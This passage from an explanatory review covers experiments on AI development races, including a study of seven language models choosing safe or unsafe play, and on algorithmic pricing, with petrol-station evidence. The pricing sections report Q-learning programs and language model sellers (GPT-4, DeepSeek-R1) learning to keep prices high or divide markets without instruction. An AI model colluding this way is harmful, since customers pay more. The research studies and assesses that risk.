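A player's position changes what an unsafe choice is worth. Suppose both players in the 60% treatment have been safe for eight rounds, except that the leader, if there is one, was unsafe once. If the ninth round turns out to be the last, a player gains or loses the following amounts by choosing unsafe instead of safe (again this text's own calculation):

| Player's position | If the rival is safe | If the rival is unsafe |
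|---|---|---|
| Half a step behind | +47 | +1 |
| Level | +44 | +47 |
| Half a step ahead | −6 | +41 |

A player who is behind has no prize to lose and may win half of the prize by making an unsafe choice. A leader whose rival is safe will win anyway, so going faster adds risk and almost no benefit. But a leader who expects the rival to try to catch up has a strong reason to be unsafe too.

Being behind can even be an advantage. If both players are always unsafe in the 90% treatment, each expects only 7 points, because they tie for first place and both will probably suffer a setback. If one of them is instead safe in only the first round, that player stays half a step behind, escapes the setback and expects 17 points.

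The evidence that position affected people's choices is mixed, so the paper's title claims more than its data support. When both players had just been safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each additional step a player was ahead. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one regression and not significant (p = 0.113) in another that left out players' first moves. But in the same regressions, when a player had just been unsafe, being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe play.

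A rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio was only about 1.3 and fell just short of statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han say these patterns come from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause and effect.

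Many of the race models in the earlier sections can't represent a player who falls behind during a race. Polborn's players choose only once, and no lead carries over between rounds in RAND's repeated race. Han and colleagues' conditional developers respond to a rival's last move but not to its lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of accumulating progress, by contrast, each firm's behaviour depends on two quantities, one of which is the gap between the firms. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) analyses a contest in which staying in the race costs money. The follower takes a risky move, however poor its average return, because the safe one would leave it behind. It drops out if the leader gets far enough ahead. The experiment couldn't show anyone dropping out in this way because its players paid nothing to continue.

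### Seven language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which tested seven language models in the same game: two from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google (Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). The paper calls them frontier models, but the OpenAI and Google ones come from those companies' smaller and cheaper lines. Each model played against itself.

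Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of unsafe play ran from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate for people was 56%. The paper also gives separate rates for each treatment for five of the models:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
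| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, acting unsafely in nearly every decision at 10% risk and in almost none at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. Always being safe at 60% would be the better equilibrium if players could only be always safe or always unsafe. None of the models matched the prediction based on four strategies.

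Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group the races by similar play in the first five rounds, and it found eleven groups. People's races fell into all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's into three. GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was almost the same as people's, but half of its races resembled none of the groups.

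The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of rivals, although Han and colleagues' model suggests it would. But they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

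In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers told it to act like someone who enjoys risk, the pattern reversed, and it was unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe play puts a player in the lead, so leaders are disproportionately players who were already reckless. The human experiment's evidence on position has the same problem.

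A model can also produce a legal move without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model that wasn't in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. Its play also varied with the story around the game and the letters that stood for the two actions. These results are a good reason to test comprehension first, but they don't show how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the race.

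### Stand-ins for people?

Some economists hope to use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes one such proposal by John Horton and suggests using the models to try out experiments before running them on people. This modest use could reveal confusing instructions or a badly chosen payoff. To use the models' answers as evidence about people, researchers need to compare them with human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) surveys how researchers have made such comparisons, from formal statistical tests to checks that the results broadly fit economic theory.

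In the race experiments, a language model's rate of unsafe play differed by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and the boldest instructions. A researcher could therefore choose an instruction that reproduces the human average of 56% without learning anything about why people play as they do. In the human experiment, willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, had almost no relation to unsafe play.

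Language models also differ from one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 standard games. They behaved alike in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. GPT-5-nano cooperated least, yet it was the safest model in the race game, where being safe is the cooperative choice. A model's behaviour in one game can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

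The differences also change quickly. Affonso found that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A measurement of one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

It makes more sense to treat each language model as a separate kind of player. These players are worth studying because companies are starting to let language models negotiate and compete for them. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies, and the models did about as well as the best strategies. People and models will also interact with each other. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or another person. A race between human-run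 companies that take advice from AI systems might differ from both a race among people and a race among models.

### What playing by the rules can test

An experiment of this kind is a form of robustness analysis that keeps the model's rules and replaces only its assumption about how players choose with real choices. Rauhut's experiment with thieves and inspectors did the same for the inspection game. The evolutionary model's sharp switch from recklessness to safety did not appear in the race experiment, even though the participants knew the payoffs and risks exactly. We shouldn't expect it in a real race, where developers know neither.

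Defenders of the prediction could reply that £2 is a small prize, and that governments and companies have advisers and years to think. Each person also took part in only one race, and might have moved closer to equilibrium with practice, although contestants in a race to build transformative AI would have no practice either.

Confirming a prediction in an experiment would show much less, because the experimenters set all the rules, and playing the game can't show whether those rules fit real AI labs or states. In this game, a setback hurts only the winner who caused it, but most of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers would also hurt the losers and the public. Players can also see each other's progress and accumulated risk exactly, and the setback comes only after the race is over.

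Even within the rules of the game, an experiment can only show the effects of the factors it varies. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend that governments reduce competitive pressure, but every participant in their experiment faced one rival and the same prize. Without a group that had no rival or a smaller prize, we can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition.

The treatments also can't show whether people respond to total or marginal risk, because raising the maximum from 10% to 90% increased both the total risk and the risk added by each unsafe round. A further treatment could separate the two by adding a background risk, such as a 30% chance of losing everything whatever anyone did. Players who maximise their expected earnings would behave as before. If people became more careful anyway, Polborn's model, in which a background risk cancels out, would be a poor description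 of how people race, even though its algebra is correct.

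## Pricing algorithms: a simple model compared with real markets

Retail pricing is one of the few areas in which researchers can compare a simple model of AI players with records from a real market. Many sellers let software choose their prices, and economists have asked whether such programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. Restraint between rivals protects the public in the race models, but restraint between sellers means not undercutting each other, so customers pay more.

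### Two programs and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar but not identical products. Each unit costs a firm 1 to supply, and in every period each firm picks one of 15 prices. At prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

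The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy neither product. If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.473, which serves as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.925. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
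| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

A firm that undercuts the monopoly price gains about 0.074 immediately. If its rival responds with one period of competitive pricing, the firm then loses 0.114, or 0.109 after the model's 5% discount on the next period's profit. Even a one-period price war therefore makes undercutting unprofitable, provided the firms can expect one.

The programs know none of this. They use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the firms could have charged last period (225 of them) and a column for each price it could charge next. Every one of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

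new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + 0.95 × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α is 0.15 in the main experiment. A cell that holds 6 rises to 6.04 if its price earns 0.4 and the best value in the next situation is 6.2. The program usually charges the price with the highest value, but it sometimes picks one at random to learn about the others. The chance of a random pick starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

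As in the earlier models, the cost of supplying one more unit affects prices, but a fixed cost such as a software licence would not affect them unless it drove a firm out of business.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profit on a scale from 0% at the competitive level to 100% at the monopoly level. The pairs averaged 85%, and the average stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random choice.

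To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without any memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, earned little more than the competitive profit. So did programs that gave little weight to future profit. When they valued the next period's profit at 35% of the current period's, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and the coarse list of prices could account for most of that. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine collusion, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high.

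### Relaxing the assumptions one by one

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in several ways.

| Change to the model | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm's unit cost halved | 76% |
| Small random shifts in demand | 80% |
| Larger random shifts in demand | 70% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

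Profits stayed well above the competitive level in every check, though the size of the gap varied a good deal. But the checks changed one feature at a time, and real markets differ from the model in all of these ways at once. Calvano and colleagues also left out lasting changes in cost that only one firm can see. If a rival's price drops, a program can't tell whether the rival is cheating or has found a cheaper supplier, and a needless price war could follow.

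The price grid matters more than the check by Calvano and colleagues suggests. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the model and trained 1,024 pairs of programs on each of several grids. The average price was 64% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price with 15 prices, but only 24% with 100 prices. Under the demand formula, a price at the 24% level yields about 37% of the extra profit a monopolist would earn, roughly half of what Calvano and colleagues found with the same number of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained every pair for two million periods with regular restarts, while Calvano and colleagues let each pair run until it settled. The size of the effect therefore depends on training details that have nothing to do with the market.

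The programs also learn very slowly. With middling settings they needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Profits start to rise sooner, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had trained with different partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered as the new pairs kept learning, in less than a tenth of the original time. At real prices, that would still take tens of thousands of periods, or several months at five minutes each.

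Two firms may also use different software, a case Calvano and colleagues named as an open question. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment that set ordinary Q-learning against a faster version built on a neural network. The faster program exploited the slower one, and the two didn't collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), both firms used neural-network programs, which learned to collude sooner than Q-learning does, but only in some of the runs.

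Other learning methods may not raise prices at all. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods other than Q-learning in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. In 25 of the 28 possible pairings, prices ended close to the competitive level after ten million periods. When Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning with products that were perfect substitutes, the profit gain stayed above 77%. The claim that Q-learning programs learn to collude with copies of themselves is thus much more robust than the claim that pricing algorithms in general learn to collude.

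### Do the programs punish, or just fail to look?

Several economists accept that the simulated prices are high but doubt that the threat of retaliation sustains them. Such a threat would deter even a smarter competitor from undercutting the programs. But if the programs have merely failed to learn that undercutting pays, a smarter competitor would undercut them immediately, and the high prices might not last in a real market.

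John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared two ways of updating the table. A program can revise only the value of the price it charged, as in Calvano and colleagues' model, or it can also work out what every other price would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that programs designed to maximize only current profit priced competitively when they used the second method. The threat of future retaliation can't influence such programs, so their high prices under the first method must have come from not evaluating the prices they didn't charge. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that Asker and his co-authors had studied programs that explore mechanically, and reaffirmed that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

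*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin also blamed poor exploration for outcomes that look collusive. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes supporting work in which Q-learning programs that tried random prices often enough did not collude.

Arnoud den Boer and colleagues challenged the evidence for punishment itself. They showed that after one program is forced to cut its price, its rival can cut too and both prices can then recover, even when the two strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. Ruling this out requires checking every way a program could depart from its strategy. They did this for a market with two possible prices, but with 15 there are far too many strategies to list.

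Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a way to do the check with 15 prices. They stopped the programs from learning and calculated the best possible reply to each one. A single forced price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a firm that planned a sequence of prices around its rival's known reactions could raise its profit by an average of 17.5%. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss from imperfect play at 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure counts only single departures from the learned strategy, after which the program returns to it. When they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best reply still raised profit by 10.4%.

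Three of their other tests point the same way:

- When they forced a program to *raise* its price, its rival cut prices just as it did after an undercut.
- In nine pairs out of ten, the programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point, so their return after an undercut is no sign of a special response to cheating.
- When a scripted rival started with high prices and played a grim trigger, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods.

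The first of these is weaker than it looks, since a punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. Calvano and colleagues also counter that, after a small forced cut, both programs dropped their prices further before recovering, which they thought unlikely in a system that was only drifting back to its resting point. But prices can pass through a low region on the way back even when there is no punishment scheme. The calculated best reply is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because it directly tests whether undercutting is profitable. It shows that retaliation deters the simplest kind of undercutting but not the most profitable kind.

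Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the explanations lead to different predictions for a market in which one firm buys better software or keeps experimenting.

### Language models as sellers

Language models remove one obstacle, the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's price in a market with the same demand curve. They instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models were given the last 100 periods of prices and their own sales, but not the demand formula or the fact that their competitor was a machine. They could not communicate with each other. Each run lasted only 300 periods.

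Fish and colleagues tried two instructions, with 21 runs of each, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. One instruction repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, which led to profits close to a monopolist's. The other included the point that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, which led to lower prices than the first. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, when the two firms used different instructions, and when the much newer GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4.

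Fish and colleagues could rewind a run to any point, so they also tested how the models' written plans affected prices. They replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and had the model set the next price again. The price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by the same amount. This is good evidence that stated concern about price wars can raise prices, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the effect, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

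*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the result holds when sellers differ. It uses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and varies how far ahead each seller is told to look.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
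| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most kinds of difference weaken the effect, but a difference in size does not, because the larger model leads on price and the smaller one follows. Having five sellers nearly removes the effect. Given the jump to 36% with three sellers, we can't assume that each extra competitor lowers prices a little.

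How a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much as which model it uses. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that were given the full price history and posted a new price every period kept prices high, even with identical products. Models that were given a summary of their own profits and occasionally set probabilities for different prices moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Collusion can also take a form that a game-theoretic model with one product can't represent. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to supply, and they divided the markets between them.

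These markets are richer than the original, but they are still simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data on firms using language models for pricing, because the practice is so new. Evidence from a real market has to come from an older kind of software.

### What happened at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and a public database records the prices of every station in the country. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used this database for the first study of how such software affects competition in practice.

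The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted an algorithm, because stations don't announce it. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in the features of a station's pricing that they expected software to alter. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which makes it more likely that they reflect adoption.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software just when it expects its profits to change. The researchers therefore used adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand. A decision at headquarters makes a station more likely to adopt, but local conditions at one station should have little influence on that decision.

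In a 2020 draft of the study, Assad and colleagues reported these effects on margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| More than one station | 9% increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% increase |

Stations without local competitors did not benefit from the software, as they should have if it had raised margins simply by predicting demand better. This suggests that the software changed how stations compete. The contrast between one adopter and two is even stronger evidence of this, and it fits the simulations in which collusion weakened when sellers differed, although those simulations did not include human sellers.

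Margins could also have risen without the software learning anything. A brand's headquarters might have changed its pricing policy when it bought the software, which would have affected stations with local competitors most. Two stations might have bought from the same supplier, whose product could have linked their prices. The software might also follow a fixed rule, such as matching a competitor's cut within minutes. If both stations did that, neither could win customers by cutting its price, and margins would rise.

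Nobody outside the companies involved knows what software the German stations were running, but the slow learning in Calvano and colleagues' model makes it hard to believe that the same process was at work there. Programs that started untrained in 2017 would have needed years of constant price changes, and programs trained elsewhere would have lost most of their coordination when they faced a new competitor. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely for pricing. Some sellers do use software that learns. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a study in which 27% of companies that supply repricing software, mostly to online sellers, said that their algorithms teach themselves.

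The market data therefore support the direction of the simple model's conclusion that margins can rise when competing sellers all let algorithms set their prices. They add real-world evidence to simulations that had shown only that this was possible, but they cover one product in one country. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, cautiously wrote in a later summary that adoption "may have softened competition".

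The data don't support the model's numbers. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's version of the model, the average learned price was 1.775. With a unit cost of 1, that makes the margin 64% higher than at the competitive price. In the station data, margins were 28% higher for pairs of stations that both adopted the software and 9% higher across all markets with competitors. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the model's, because the stations may already have been charging more than the competitive price before adopting the software. That is another reason not to use the simulation to forecast the size of the effect in a real market.

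The petrol prices also cannot settle the dispute about punishment, because they show only what the stations charged, not how the software would have responded to a price cut that nobody made. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. An investigator could then force a price cut, as Calvano's team did, and search for the most profitable way to undercut the algorithm, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did.
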